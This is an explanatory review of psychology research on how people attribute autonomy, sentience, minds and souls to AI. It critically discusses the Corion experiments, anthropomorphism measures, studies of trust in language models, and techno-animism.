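This result is partly circular. The mind perception scale includes a question about whether Corion has feelings, and anyone who has just read about its moods will probably agree that it does. Scores for mind perception and perceived sentience correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 in the four experiments, so the two scales largely measure the same thing. Koban and Banks's findings on the robot Ray support the general point better, because they asked whether Ray had a mind without mentioning feelings.

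Pauketat and colleagues also ran exploratory factor analyses on the ratings to see whether the three scales measure different things. They found three dimensions, with sentience separate from autonomy and explaining more of the variation in mind perception than any other dimension. They suggest that sentience may differ from the older "experience" scale, which also involves having a body and assumptions from biology. The separation between sentience and autonomy is encouraging, but it partly reflects the design of the experiments. Half the participants read that Corion is autonomous and an independent half read that it is sentient, which is bound to make the two ratings vary separately to some extent. In Experiment 2, where only the description of sentience varied, perceived autonomy and perceived sentience correlated at 0.78. It is still unknown whether people separate the two when they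 think about a chatbot they actually use.

### Moral consideration

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did. Sentience likely has a small advantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on minds. In Experiment 3, sentience affected moral treatment nearly twice as much as autonomy did, but in Experiment 4, which had twice as many people, the effects were almost equal. Across both moral measures in these two experiments, the average effect was about 0.30 for sentience and about 0.20 for autonomy. Autonomy had the larger effects in the experiments that varied one capacity at a time (0.44 and 0.33, against 0.24 and 0.26 for sentience), but those figures come from different groups of people, and some of autonomy's effect probably came from readers inferring sentience.

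In Experiment 4, people who read about a Corion with neither autonomy nor sentience gave AIs the least moral consideration. Either capacity alone raised it, and having both added little more. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one capacity depends on whether the other is present. It appeared on both moral measures in Experiment 4 and on scope of justice in Experiment 3. On moral treatment in Experiment 3, ratings were higher for a Corion with both capacities than for one with autonomy alone, but not higher than for one with sentience alone.

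People may withhold moral consideration from a machine that is plainly a tool, and grant it once anything makes the machine seem like more than that. If so, autonomy and sentience may both affect reactions by creating a broader impression, such as that Corion is like a human or is a person in the everyday sense. If each capacity mattered for its own reasons, their effects would be more likely to add up. But people may also think that one good reason to be considerate is enough, and the result fits that equally well. Readers of the version with neither capacity also saw fourteen statements about what Corion cannot do, which may have lowered their ratings. Without a neutral description for comparison, there is no way to tell by how much.

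Exploratory path analyses of Experiment 4 estimated how much of the descriptions' effect on people's reactions passed through the capacities people perceived in the AI. Pauketat and colleagues say that autonomy made people perceive more sentience, and that perceived sentience explained their moral responses. If so, perceived sentience would account for both effects.

The effect sizes in Experiment 4 do not fit very well with the idea that autonomy affects moral treatment only through perceived sentience. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived sentience by 2.55 and moral treatment by 0.28. Describing it as autonomous raised perceived sentience by only 0.24, but raised moral treatment by nearly as much as the sentience description did. If perceived sentience were the only route, and each step on that scale counted equally, autonomy should have raised moral treatment by about 0.03. Perhaps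 even a slight suspicion that Corion feels something makes people more considerate, or else autonomy matters to them for some other reason. The path analyses can't show which explanation is right, because Pauketat and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random but could only measure the perceptions. People who saw more feeling in Corion may also have differed in other ways.

### Perceived threat

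Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small and shrank from 0.28 to 0.24 to 0.11. In Experiment 4 it was only just significant, and no two of the four groups differed reliably.

Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where participants knew nothing about Corion's autonomy. It had no detectable effect in Experiments 3 and 4, where participants knew about Corion's autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a description of sentience alone also makes people think of autonomy, and that people find the autonomy threatening rather than the sentience. Their path analyses for Experiment 4 gave some preliminary support to the idea that sentience increases perceived autonomy, which then increases perceived harm.

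A rough calculation suggests that inferred autonomy may explain only about half of the effect on perceived harm in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, a change of 3.20 in perceived autonomy came with a change of 0.28 in perceived harm. Perceived autonomy rose by about half as much in Experiment 2, so at the same ratio perceived harm should have risen by about 0.14, but it rose by 0.32. This estimate is imprecise enough that the real effect could be as low as 0.14. The explanation fits Experiments 3 and 4 better, because the spillover there was so small that it would have changed perceived harm by 0.03 or less, which the experiments could not have detected.

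Experiment 2 also ran before ChatGPT's release, and Experiment 3 ran after it. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the change in news coverage may also explain the different results. Sentience still had no effect on perceived harm in Experiment 4, which did not use the labels, so the labels are a less likely explanation, but that experiment could not rule out the difference in timing. The finding that sentience threatens people only when autonomy is left unstated therefore depends on comparing one small experiment with two later ones. Rerunning Experiment 2 today would be an inexpensive way to check it.

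The word "unlimited" may also have helped to make Corion threatening in Experiment 2. A machine with unlimited senses could watch and listen to everyone, which is alarming whether or not it feels anything, and such senses go far beyond what sentience means for a person or an animal. But sentience did not raise perceived harm in Experiments 3 and 4, which reused the descriptions from the earlier experiments, so the wording was not enough to raise it there.

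These results seem to conflict with Gray and Wegner's finding that people were uneasy about a supercomputer with feelings but not about one that planned ahead, but the two studies measured different reactions. A being can be creepy without seeming likely to hurt anyone, and Pauketat and colleagues did not ask whether Corion was creepy. Their questions about harm also mix threats to safety and resources with threats to human identity, and a feeling machine might mainly threaten identity. However, research they cite on what people regard as the essence of being human suggests that machines are more threatening when they share capacities people consider uniquely human, such as autonomy, than when they share capacities that chimpanzees and chickens also have, such as pain. An experiment with separate questions for each kind of threat, as in the study by Złotowski and colleagues, could test whether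 a feeling machine mainly threatens identity.

### Support for bans

Autonomy never had a significant effect on support for bans. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4, the largest of the three. One or both of the earlier effects may well be due to chance.

Beliefs about machine minds may still influence policy views. People who saw more harm in AI were also more in favour of bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But autonomy changed perceived harm only a little, so any resulting effect on support for bans would be even smaller and easy to miss. The policy questions were also not closely related to Corion, the office assistant participants read about. One concerned AI-enhanced humans, which the description of Corion didn't cover. Another asked about a ban on developing sentience, which is much closer to the description,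 but the results were the same when Pauketat and colleagues left it out. They suggest that what people learn about one AI may have little effect on the policies they want for all AIs.

### Which capacity has the larger effect

Pauketat and colleagues pooled 42 effect sizes to compare the two capacities overall. Experiments 1 and 2 each contributed one effect size for each of the seven ratings, and Experiments 3 and 4 each contributed two per rating. The average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, a clear statistical difference.

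Both averages are much larger than any effect on moral consideration, threat or bans because they include the manipulation checks, where effects of around 3 show little more than that people had read the text. Pauketat and colleagues found consistent results when they repeated the analysis without perceived autonomy and perceived sentience. But they kept mind perception, which overlaps heavily with perceived sentience and was affected much more by the sentience description than by the autonomy one. Averaging only the four ratings of AI in general in the table above gives about 0.2 for each capacity. Describing an assistant as sentient changes what people think of its mind much more than describing it as autonomous does, but the two descriptions have about the same modest effect on how people think AIs should be treated or regulated and on how threatening they find them.

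### What every Corion has in common

Every version of Corion has a name and colleagues and is called "they". Even the Corion that cannot turn itself on has a boss who blames it for a mistake. Because these human-like features are the same in every group, they can't explain why the groups reacted differently. But Pauketat and colleagues never removed them, so the experiments can't show whether autonomy and sentience would have the same effects in a nameless program that nobody treats as a worker. The effects might be weaker there, because nothing else would encourage people to think of the program as someone. They might also be stronger, because the Corion with neither capacity may already get some sympathy when its boss blames it.

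The story about the unfair afternoon may also favour sentience over autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues' example of the harmed robot suggests that mistreatment makes people think more about feeling than about autonomy. All their participants read about a Corion that had been treated badly, and none read about a Corion making a decision for someone else. If the story had been about an assistant that manages a patient's medication, autonomy might well have raised perceived harm by more than 0.1 or 0.2.

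The unfairness of the overtime probably also meant different things in different versions. For a sentient Corion, overtime could be unpleasant. For an autonomous Corion, it means giving up its own plans, which is odd for an assistant that supposedly acts completely independently. For a Corion with neither capacity, overtime isn't obviously bad. Some of the rise in moral consideration may therefore depend on the mistreatment, and may not appear for an autonomous or sentient AI that isn't mistreated.

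The feelings in the breeze story are also all pleasant. The statements mention mild irritation, but Corion never suffers in the story, and a Corion in pain might have a larger moral effect than a contented one. Malle found that people treat positive and negative feelings as separate when they think about what robots should be able to do, which is a reason to test the two separately.

Reading about an assistant is also different from using one. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that sentient AI would still be hypothetical in a study of real interaction. That reply is fair for sentience but less convincing for autonomy, since researchers could give people real assistants that differ in how much they do without instructions.

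### Beliefs the participants brought with them

In Experiments 1 and 2, Pauketat and colleagues also measured techno-animism and the general tendency to anthropomorphise, which might compete with autonomy and sentience as explanations for people's reactions. Three statements measured techno-animism, including one about the spirits of humans, natural entities and robots or AIs interacting with each other. Eight questions measured the tendency to anthropomorphise, for example how far a tree has a mind of its own. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier survey of 300 US Americans, tested both as possible predictors of moral concern for AIs, along with many others, such as openness to experience, being a science fiction fan and seeing AI as a threat to human identity.

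Pauketat and colleagues planned to test the effects of autonomy and sentience with an analysis of covariance, which would compare the groups after adjusting for participants' tendencies to see minds and spirits in things. One of the method's statistical assumptions was not met, so they made simpler comparisons their main results and put the planned analyses in a supplement. They report that the effects were similar after the adjustment, which is some evidence that the reactions did not come only from people with strong tendencies of this kind.

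Participants answered both questionnaires after reading about Corion and rating it, which limits what the adjustment can show. Reading about an assistant that enjoys a breeze may make people more willing to say that a tree has a mind or that a machine has a spirit. Their answers would then partly reflect the description, and adjusting for them could remove some of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

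## Anthropomorphism as design, inference and habit of mind

The Corion experiments adjusted for anthropomorphism in the sense of participants' general habit of seeing minds in things. Researchers also use the word for human-like features that designers build into a system, and for an observer's conclusion that a particular system has human traits. A study can account for one of these without accounting for the other two.

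Maya, the travel assistant with the warm voice and good moods, can illustrate how human-like design, inference and habit of mind can each occur without the others. The engineer who wrote Maya's cheerful lines hears them all day and never thinks that Maya is enjoying itself, so the design is human-like but she draws no inference from it. Suppose the company then removes the name, the voice and the moods. A traveller whose booking fails three times may still decide that the program is being stubborn, although almost nothing in the design suggests it. Another traveller has the habit of talking to his houseplants and thinking the sea has moods, but he doesn't apply it to the original Maya, because he once worked in a call centre and takes Maya for a set of recordings.

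If the voice itself makes travellers uneasy, a plainer voice will help. If they are uneasy because they have concluded that Maya has feelings, a sentence about how Maya works might help more, even if the voice stays the same. If the unease comes mainly from a few people who tend to see minds in all sorts of things, they will probably feel it with any assistant the company offers.

### Why people see human traits in things

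In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) define anthropomorphism as a tendency to see human-like characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions in the real or imagined behavior of nonhuman things. Their three-factor theory aims to explain when people do this.

One factor in anthropomorphism is what people already know, which Epley and colleagues call elicited agent knowledge. Most people know far more about being human than about being a computer or a beetle, so when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar, their knowledge of humans comes to mind first. They rely on it more when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit, and a face or a voice makes it seem to fit better. Other knowledge can replace this first guess, as it does for the engineer, who knows exactly why Maya sounds cheerful.

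The other two factors are motives. The first, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and understand what other agents do. People don't need to explain a program that works as expected, but when one fails for no visible reason, they may explain the failure by calling the program stubborn. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, tested this motive in five studies and found that people anthropomorphised more when a thing was unpredictable or when they had an incentive to master it.

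Sociality motivation is the wish for company. People who lack human contact may look for company elsewhere, and they can find it more easily in something that seems to have a mind. *Social perception of robots is shaped by beliefs about their minds* (Momen, Hugenberg and Wiese, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers made people feel lonely and then showed them faces partway between a doll and a human. The lonely participants were more likely to see the faces as alive and having an inner life.

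Loneliness and confusion vary from day to day, so the theory implies that a person may attribute more human qualities to the same chatbot on some days than on others. Neither a list of the chatbot's features nor a questionnaire about the person's general habits would show this variation.

The theory also suggests another reason participants in the first Corion experiment credited the autonomous version with some feeling. An assistant that drops its calculations to read about the wind is hard to predict, and unpredictability alone may lead people to look for a mind behind the behaviour. If so, some of the apparent overlap between autonomy and sentience comes from people trying to explain odd behaviour. A simple test would be to ask participants how predictable Corion seemed.

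### Treating computers socially without believing in their minds

According to the Computers Are Social Actors theory, people can also treat a machine as a social partner without drawing any conclusion about it, because cues such as polite language, taking turns or a consistent personality set off habits they have practised all their lives with other people.

*Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of slides from Metzgar's doctoral research at Princeton, summarises some of the evidence. Nass and Moon reported in 2000 that people are polite to computers, return favours to them and apply gender stereotypes to them based on their voices. Other researchers found that people hesitate to hit a robot or switch it off. Presumably few of these people would have said that rudeness bothers a computer.

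Pauketat and colleagues distinguish this social response from anthropomorphism by treating the response as unconscious and anthropomorphism as intentional. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the traveller who calls the program stubborn may not know whether he means it. They also cite later research suggesting that social responses to computers may develop with repeated exposure, and that they depend on how new the technology is. If so, these responses are less automatic than the original theory implied.

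One way to test the theory is to keep the cues the same and change only what people believe. Metzgar and colleagues did this with 23 people, who each had 40 spoken conversations in a brain scanner. Each partner was labelled "human" or "AI", but all were AIs with the same instructions. If people responded only to cues, the labels should have made no difference.

Participants spoke more words to partners labelled human, felt more connected to them and rated those conversations as better. But nine of twelve measures of how people spoke, including politeness and positive tone, did not differ reliably between the labels. Politeness may be largely automatic, while a sense of connection depends on what people believe. This explanation is tentative because the study is unpublished and so small that it could easily have missed a modest difference in politeness.

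### Measuring the general habit

The usual measure of people's general tendency to anthropomorphize is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced in *Who Sees Human?* They argue that individual differences in this tendency are stable and predict how much moral care people give an agent and how much responsibility and trust they place in it.

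The questionnaire has 15 items, which the HRI Scale Database reproduces in *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). Two of them are "To what extent does a car have free will?" and "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" The items combine five mental traits with three kinds of thing:

| Trait | Animal | Machine | Natural thing |
|---|---|---|---|
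| Free will | Fish | Car | Mountain |
| Intentions | Cow | Technology in general | Wind |
| Emotions | Cheetah | Television set | The environment |
| A mind of its own | Insect | Computer | Tree |
| Consciousness | Reptile | Robot | Ocean |

People answer each item on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers usually add up the answers.

The middle column shows the problem for research on AI. Someone who believes that robots are conscious gets a higher score for that reason alone. If a researcher then finds that people with high scores are more concerned about how humans treat robots, part of the result is that people who think robots are conscious care about robots. Because the researcher has partly measured the same belief twice, a general habit appears to explain a specific belief.

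The rows also overlap with the capacities in the Corion experiments. Free will is close to autonomy, and emotions and consciousness are close to sentience. The last column overlaps with animism, since a person who thinks the ocean is conscious may well believe that it has a spirit. A high rating in the animal column may reflect knowledge of cheetahs more than a readiness to see human traits in things, since many people who study animals would say that a cheetah has emotions.

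Waytz and colleagues added 15 control items unrelated to minds. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, a brain-imaging study that used the questionnaire, gives the example of rating how lethargic the average camera is. People who give high ratings to everything will also score high on these items, so researchers can adjust for that habit. The correction is rough because answers to the control items were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, against 0.80 for the main items). It also does not address the overlap with beliefs about machines.

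Researchers often shorten the questionnaire, and they don't always keep the same items. *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, a study of the gender people see in robots, used five items. The Corion experiments used eight, including the tree item, and how much the adjustment overlaps with sentience depends on the other seven. If those include the robot and computer items, the scale partly measures beliefs about machine minds. If none of them concerns machines, the overlap is mainly with animism, and the adjustment is safer.

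Another scale, the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, concerns everyday thoughts and behaviour. As *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes it, people rate how well 20 statements fit them, such as wondering whether a computer runs slowly on purpose after they have shouted at it, or having felt as a child that some toys were in a bad mood. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts this intuitive anthropomorphism with the abstract judgements that the 2010 questionnaire requires. The childhood items are attractive for research on AI because a memory of keeping toys together so that none felt lonely probably overlaps much less with a person's current views on machine consciousness.

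The general tendency to anthropomorphise also only weakly predicts what people infer about particular things. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* tested 305 people in Germany, Canada and Denmark with a nine-item version of the questionnaire, and found no significant relationship between their scores and how much they anthropomorphised house fronts. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”*, a study of robot pets, the scores explained about 6 percent of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and 4 percent in how open people were to having them as companions. Even those figures may be partly due to items that mention machines.

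### Separating appearance from mind

A change to a system's design often changes what people infer about its mind. In *Robots with Display Screens*, people saw more mind in a robot when its screen showed a more human-like face. If they also liked or feared that robot more, an experimenter could not tell whether they were reacting to the face or to the mind they saw in it. In *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, Abubshait and Wiese (2017) varied an agent's appearance and behaviour separately and concluded that the two influence different aspects of how people interact with it.

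Researchers can also keep the appearance the same and change what people believe they are looking at. Momen and colleagues told participants that they were working with a designer of androids, robots almost indistinguishable from humans, and showed them pictures of such robots. Participants then memorised 20 faces labelled "human" and 20 labelled "android". All of the faces were photographs of real men, and the researchers assigned the labels at random.

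After each set, participants had to recognise the faces they had seen among new ones, with half of the faces upside down. Turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces much more than recognition of objects, so psychologists use the size of the loss as a sign of how far people are processing something as a face. The loss was large for the supposed humans (*d* = 0.97) and about half that for the supposed androids (*d* = 0.48). People evidently processed a human face less as a face when they thought it belonged to a machine.

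The result comes from only 90 of the 233 participants. Momen and colleagues excluded 44 who recognised faces no better than chance and 99 who did not believe the story about the android designer. When they put those 99 back into the analysis, the difference between the labels was no longer significant. They conclude that the effect requires real belief, which is plausible, but people who believe such a story may also differ from sceptics in other ways. Despite the paper's title, the labels also concern more than minds, since someone who thinks a face belongs to an android also thinks the android was never born and isn't alive.

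Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, had participants read about a robot called Ellix without seeing a picture of it, which removed the influence of appearance, as Gray and Wegner had done with their imaginary supercomputer. Participants read either that Ellix could think and feel or that it was a tool that carried out everyday tasks and only followed instructions. The researchers ran the study with 391 people, mostly young Germans, and again with 617 people from across the United States.

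On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans rated the Ellix with a mind 3.38 for eeriness and the tool 1.91. The Americans rated them 3.78 and 2.40. In 2017, Stein and Ohler had named this kind of reaction the "uncanny valley of mind", after the older idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. In these experiments, a description of mental abilities was enough to produce it. But the description gave Ellix both thinking and feeling, so the results can't show which of them people found eerie.

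Grundke and colleagues also measured participants' general tendency to anthropomorphise, using 12 items from the 2010 questionnaire. They did this before participants read about Ellix, which is a better order than in the Corion experiments. They expected people with a stronger tendency to find both robots less eerie, and in particular to be less bothered by a robot having a mind.

The tendency was almost unrelated to eeriness, with correlations of 0.05 in Germany and −0.04 in the United States. The second prediction had more support. In both countries, the gap between the two robots was smaller among people with a stronger tendency, though neither result quite reached statistical significance. Two results this close to significance and in the same direction make a small real effect fairly likely.

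That effect would count against the idea that eeriness comes from a habit of seeing minds in things. On the published estimates, the gap in the American experiment was about 1.65 points for people one standard deviation below average in this tendency and about 1.1 points for people one standard deviation above. The people least inclined to see minds in cars and mountains were, if anything, the most unsettled by a robot that had one. Perhaps they more firmly expect machines not to feel.

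Negative attitudes towards robots were a much better predictor. They explained an additional 20 percent of the variation in eeriness in the German experiment and 28 percent in the American one, after controlling for which robot people had read about. But this result is also partly circular, because one of the attitude items is a feeling that robots will dominate society in the future, and people who agree with it could be expected to find a thinking robot creepy.

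### Cues, labels and kindness

What a system does or expresses can change what people infer about it, even if its body stays the same. According to Metzgar's summary, a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues found that people saw more consciousness in an AI when it reflected on itself and expressed emotion. In *Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans*, people thought an android was more able to feel when it pretended to have an imagination like a human's. Imagination is not feeling, so people were again inferring a capacity that the system had not claimed. A designer who adds talk of imagination to make a chatbot more entertaining may therefore change beliefs about its sentience by accident.

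Some cues have little to do with human traits. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* cites an experiment by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt in which a robot's name and place of production marked it as belonging either to participants' own group or to another. Participants liked the robot from their own group more and anthropomorphised it more. Since where a robot was made is no evidence of what it can feel, it seems more likely that participants felt closer to one robot and then saw more of a person in it.

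The main experiment in that paper supports the idea that reactions can come first. People who imagined others treating a robot kindly became more willing to attribute a mind to it, especially the capacity for pleasure. The more mind they attributed to it, the more positive their attitudes were. The paper calls this "dyadic completion". People expect a good deed to benefit someone, so when they imagine kindness toward a robot, they see the robot as able to enjoy it.

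This complicates the account in which people notice a cue, attribute a capacity and then react. Someone who is kind to a chatbot out of politeness may come to think that it appreciates the kindness, so a survey correlation between kindness and perceived feeling doesn't show which came first. The Corion story about unfair overtime might have had a similar effect. A wrong seems to need a victim, so participants may have attributed some feeling to the assistant because the boss had mistreated it.

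### Trust in intelligence and trust in feeling

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that seeing more of a human trait in a system affects trust differently depending on the trait, which suggests that anthropomorphism is not a single quantity. Their 410 participants rated how far a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had consciousness and other mental states. They then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after getting advice from a language model.

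Participants who thought the model was more intelligent, meaning able to reason and plan, were much more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, were less likely to. For consciousness in particular, the researchers found strong evidence against a positive relationship with taking advice, not just a lack of evidence for one.

Measuring what people did with the advice is a strength, because people can say they trust a system and then ignore it. The ratings also came before the decisions, so following the advice in the experiment can't have produced the ratings. But Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs about the model and did not assign those beliefs at random. People who had received good advice from chatbots might both rate them as intelligent and keep following them. In that case, the intelligence ratings would be as much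 a result of earlier trust as a reason people followed the advice.

The negative relationship with attributed experience is harder to explain by familiarity. Metzgar cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. If frequent users also take more advice, the relationship should have been positive. More likely, people think emotions impair good judgement, or they expect a machine with feelings to have interests of its own. People who attribute feelings to language models may also differ from others in some way that nobody measured.

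The same 2024 study found that about two-thirds of US adults were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, far more than the 10 percent who called it sentient in the survey by Anthis and colleagues. One figure is about consciousness and the other about sentience, and it is also easier to attribute a little of a quality to a system than to say outright that the system has it. Comparing such figures requires knowing whether people rated a degree or answered yes or no.

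Banks and Li found that people who credited AI with more experience saw more potential for closeness with Jackie, whereas in this study people who did so took less advice. Both results are correlations, but together they suggest that attributing feelings to AI may make it more appealing as a companion and less influential as an adviser. A single score for anthropomorphism would hide this difference, because a high score could come from attributing either intelligence or feeling.

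### Is perceived sentience just anthropomorphism?

Pain, pleasure and moods are human traits, so someone who thinks that an AI has them is anthropomorphising it by definition. Epley and colleagues include emotions in their definition of anthropomorphism. On this view, seeing Corion as sentient is part of anthropomorphising it, so the two can't be separate causes of people's reactions.

Although sentience belongs to a larger category, researchers can measure its effect by varying it while keeping the rest of the category the same. The Corion experiments did this by giving every version the same name, colleagues and boss.

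The harder, practical problem is that raising one part may raise others. For example, people who read that Corion feels also concluded that it could make choices. Pauketat and colleagues checked for that inference, but none of their seven ratings covered how human Corion seemed overall. Some of the effect of sentience on moral consideration could therefore come from Corion seeming more human.

The objection also wrongly assumes that sentience is distinctively human. Few people would say that dog owners are treating their dogs as human when they think that stepping on a paw hurts. People also attributed more feeling to Jennie, the robot puppy, than to robots that look much more human. Researchers should therefore be able to describe an AI whose feelings are nothing like a human's, such as one that finds some magnetic fields pleasant and others painful, and that has no name, voice or colleagues.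 If people gave it as much moral consideration as an AI that enjoys a breeze, resemblance to humans would probably not be the reason.

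## The belief that machines have souls or spirits

Someone who sees little resemblance between a machine and a human may still believe that the machine has a soul or spirit. This belief is called techno-animism. It extends animism, the much older belief that animals, rivers, mountains or tools have souls or spirits. In Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, spirits called kami can live in manufactured objects as well as natural ones.

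Researchers define "techno-animism" differently. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) uses it only for the belief that artificial entities can have spirits, whereas the definition in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* also includes a "lifeforce, or degree of personhood". The narrower definition is better for finding out what causes a reaction, because a user who treats a chatbot as a person in the everyday sense, as someone to confide in, may not believe in spirits.

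### Soul and mind

"Soul" and "mind" both refer to an inner life, and people sometimes use the words interchangeably, but they hold different beliefs about the two. Few believers think a concussion that damages someone's mind can also damage the soul, and people pray for the souls of the dead but not for their minds.

The psychologists Rebekah Richert and Paul Harris found in 2006 that even children distinguish the soul from the mind. The children were more likely to say that baptism changes a baby's soul than its mind or brain. In their 2008 study, adults connected thinking and the brain more closely with the mind than with the soul, and were more likely to believe that the soul continues after death than that the mind does. Baptism is a Christian rite, so these results may not hold where people have other ideas about souls.

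If people think of souls this way, a chatbot's behaviour gives them much less evidence about its soul than about its mind. It answers questions, remembers a conversation and makes plans, which all look like signs of a mind, but nothing it does could show whether part of it would survive being switched off. Beliefs about a machine's soul should therefore depend more on what the observer already believed and less on the machine's design.

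Psychologists disagree about where such beliefs come from. Paul Bloom argued in 2004 that people are natural dualists, who from early childhood think of minds or souls as separate from bodies. If he is right, people should find it fairly easy to imagine a soul in a robot, since a soul wouldn't depend on a human body. Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman disputed this in 2021, arguing that people naturally think of persons as having both minds and bodies, and learn about bodiless spirits and gods from their culture. On that view, belief in machine souls should vary a good deal with what people have learned about souls.

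### A robot dog's funeral and three other cases

If belief in a machine's soul and belief in its feelings are separate, all four combinations should be possible.

| | Thinks the machine can feel | Thinks the machine cannot feel |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it has a soul | A user who believes that a companion chatbot has a spirit and that harsh words hurt it | An owner who gives a robot dog a temple funeral but doesn't think it ever felt pain |
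| Thinks it has no soul | A believer who holds that only God gives souls but accepts that a machine might suffer | An owner who puts a broken robot dog out with the recycling |

Beginning in 2015, the Japanese repair company A-Fun arranged funerals for hundreds of broken Aibo robot dogs at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Chiba, near Tokyo, and afterwards used their parts to mend other dogs. Sony began selling Aibo in 1999 and stopped making it in 2006. A-Fun took over repairs after Sony stopped doing them.

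We can't tell what owners believe about Aibo from the fact that they hold a funeral for it. Some may think the robot dog has a spirit that needs a farewell, while others may just be grateful for years of company. Owners can also take part without thinking that the dog could feel. Japanese temples and shrines have long held services for worn-out sewing needles, which people stick into soft tofu so that the needles can rest after their hard work. Presumably, hardly any of these people think that needles feel pain.

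In 1950, Alan Turing discussed the argument that machines can't think because thinking requires an immortal soul and God gives such souls only to humans. Turing replied that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an animal, and could do the same for a machine. The believer in the grid is less strict and doesn't need this reply, because she does not think that feeling requires a soul. Many Christians already believe that dogs can suffer but do not have immortal souls.

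The two beliefs could also lead to different reactions. An owner who believes Aibo has a spirit but doesn't feel pain might refuse to throw it away, but not mind much when a child kicks it. Someone who thinks it can suffer but has no soul might mind the kick, but be willing to throw the dog away once it has stopped working for good. Both might say yes if asked only whether robots deserve respect.

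### Measuring techno-animism

The 2022 survey by Pauketat and Anthis was, as far as they knew, the first to measure techno-animist beliefs in adults. An earlier study had found such beliefs in children under 12 who had interacted with a robot. The survey asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with four statements:

- artificial beings contain a spirit;
- the spirits of human, natural and artificial beings can interact with each other;
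- the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are vague and interchangeable;
- human beings contain a spirit.

Pauketat and Anthis dropped the last statement because answers to it did not fit well with answers to the others, which raised the scale's reliability from 0.68 to 0.77. The poor fit is what one would expect if many people believe that humans have spirits and machines don't. It suggests that techno-animism is more than a by-product of a general belief in souls.

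The statement about boundaries is a weaker measure than the first two because it doesn't mention spirits. Someone thinking of pacemakers and brain implants might agree with it and still find the idea of a machine spirit absurd.

Pauketat and Anthis analysed responses from 283 people, after excluding 17 who failed an attention check. They used regression, which estimates how strongly each predictor is associated with an outcome when the others are held constant. They added the predictors in stages, starting with demographics. They added techno-animism and the general tendency to anthropomorphise at the same stage, along with global citizenship, openness to experience, and how far people thought that those close to them valued humans over other beings. Each coefficient for techno-animism therefore estimates its association with an outcome among people with similar anthropomorphism scores, and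 each coefficient for anthropomorphism does the same among people with similar techno-animism scores.

The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. Coefficients in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Techno-animism | Tendency to anthropomorphise |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting future AIs to have minds | 0.28 | (0.08) |
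| Denying that fairness applies to AIs | −0.38 | (−0.07) |
| Concern for 12 kinds of being, from family members to robots | (0.02) | (0.07) |

The link with fairness is substantial. The model predicts that two people three points apart in techno-animism will differ by about 1.3 points on the seven-point fairness scale. But people who believed in machine spirits did not show wider moral concern overall, so their views on AI apparently did not just reflect a generous attitude to everything.

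Anthropomorphism was a much weaker predictor than Pauketat and Anthis had expected. Of the nine outcomes in the survey, it predicted only how much mind people saw in current AIs and how much they valued current AIs' feelings. This is surprising because at least one of the eight items used to measure anthropomorphism concerned robot consciousness.

Part of techno-animism's success as a predictor may come from the format of the survey questions. Respondents rated their agreement with both the techno-animism and the fairness statements, and agreeing always favoured the machines, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would produce a link between the two. That can't be the whole explanation, because techno-animism also predicted ratings of future AIs' minds, which used a different kind of scale.

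### What remains after other beliefs

The later stages added attitudes to technology and then emotions. One of these attitudes was substratism, a prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material. It was the strongest predictor of denying that fairness applies to AIs, with a coefficient of 0.48. The tables give each predictor's coefficient only for the stage at which it entered, so they don't show how much of techno-animism's link remained after the later predictors were added. Some of it probably disappeared, since a person who believes that machines have spirits is unlikely to care much what the machines are made of.

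*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) gives a better idea of what remains after adjusting for other predictors. Its analysis was larger and entered all the predictors together, using answers from 2,401 US adults in the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys. Respondents imagined a future with widespread sentient AI and made six forecasts, such as how cruelly people would treat the AIs and whether AI welfare would be an important social issue. The survey measured techno-animism with only the first two statements, both of which mention spirits.

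Techno-animism predicted five of the six forecasts even with anthropomorphism, mind perception, perceived threat and demographics in the same model. The exception was whether people expected scientists to use sentient AIs as research subjects. For cruelty, the coefficient was 0.19 for techno-animism, 0.18 for anthropomorphism and 0.14 for mind perception. For exploiting AIs' labour, techno-animism had the smallest of the three coefficients, at 0.09.

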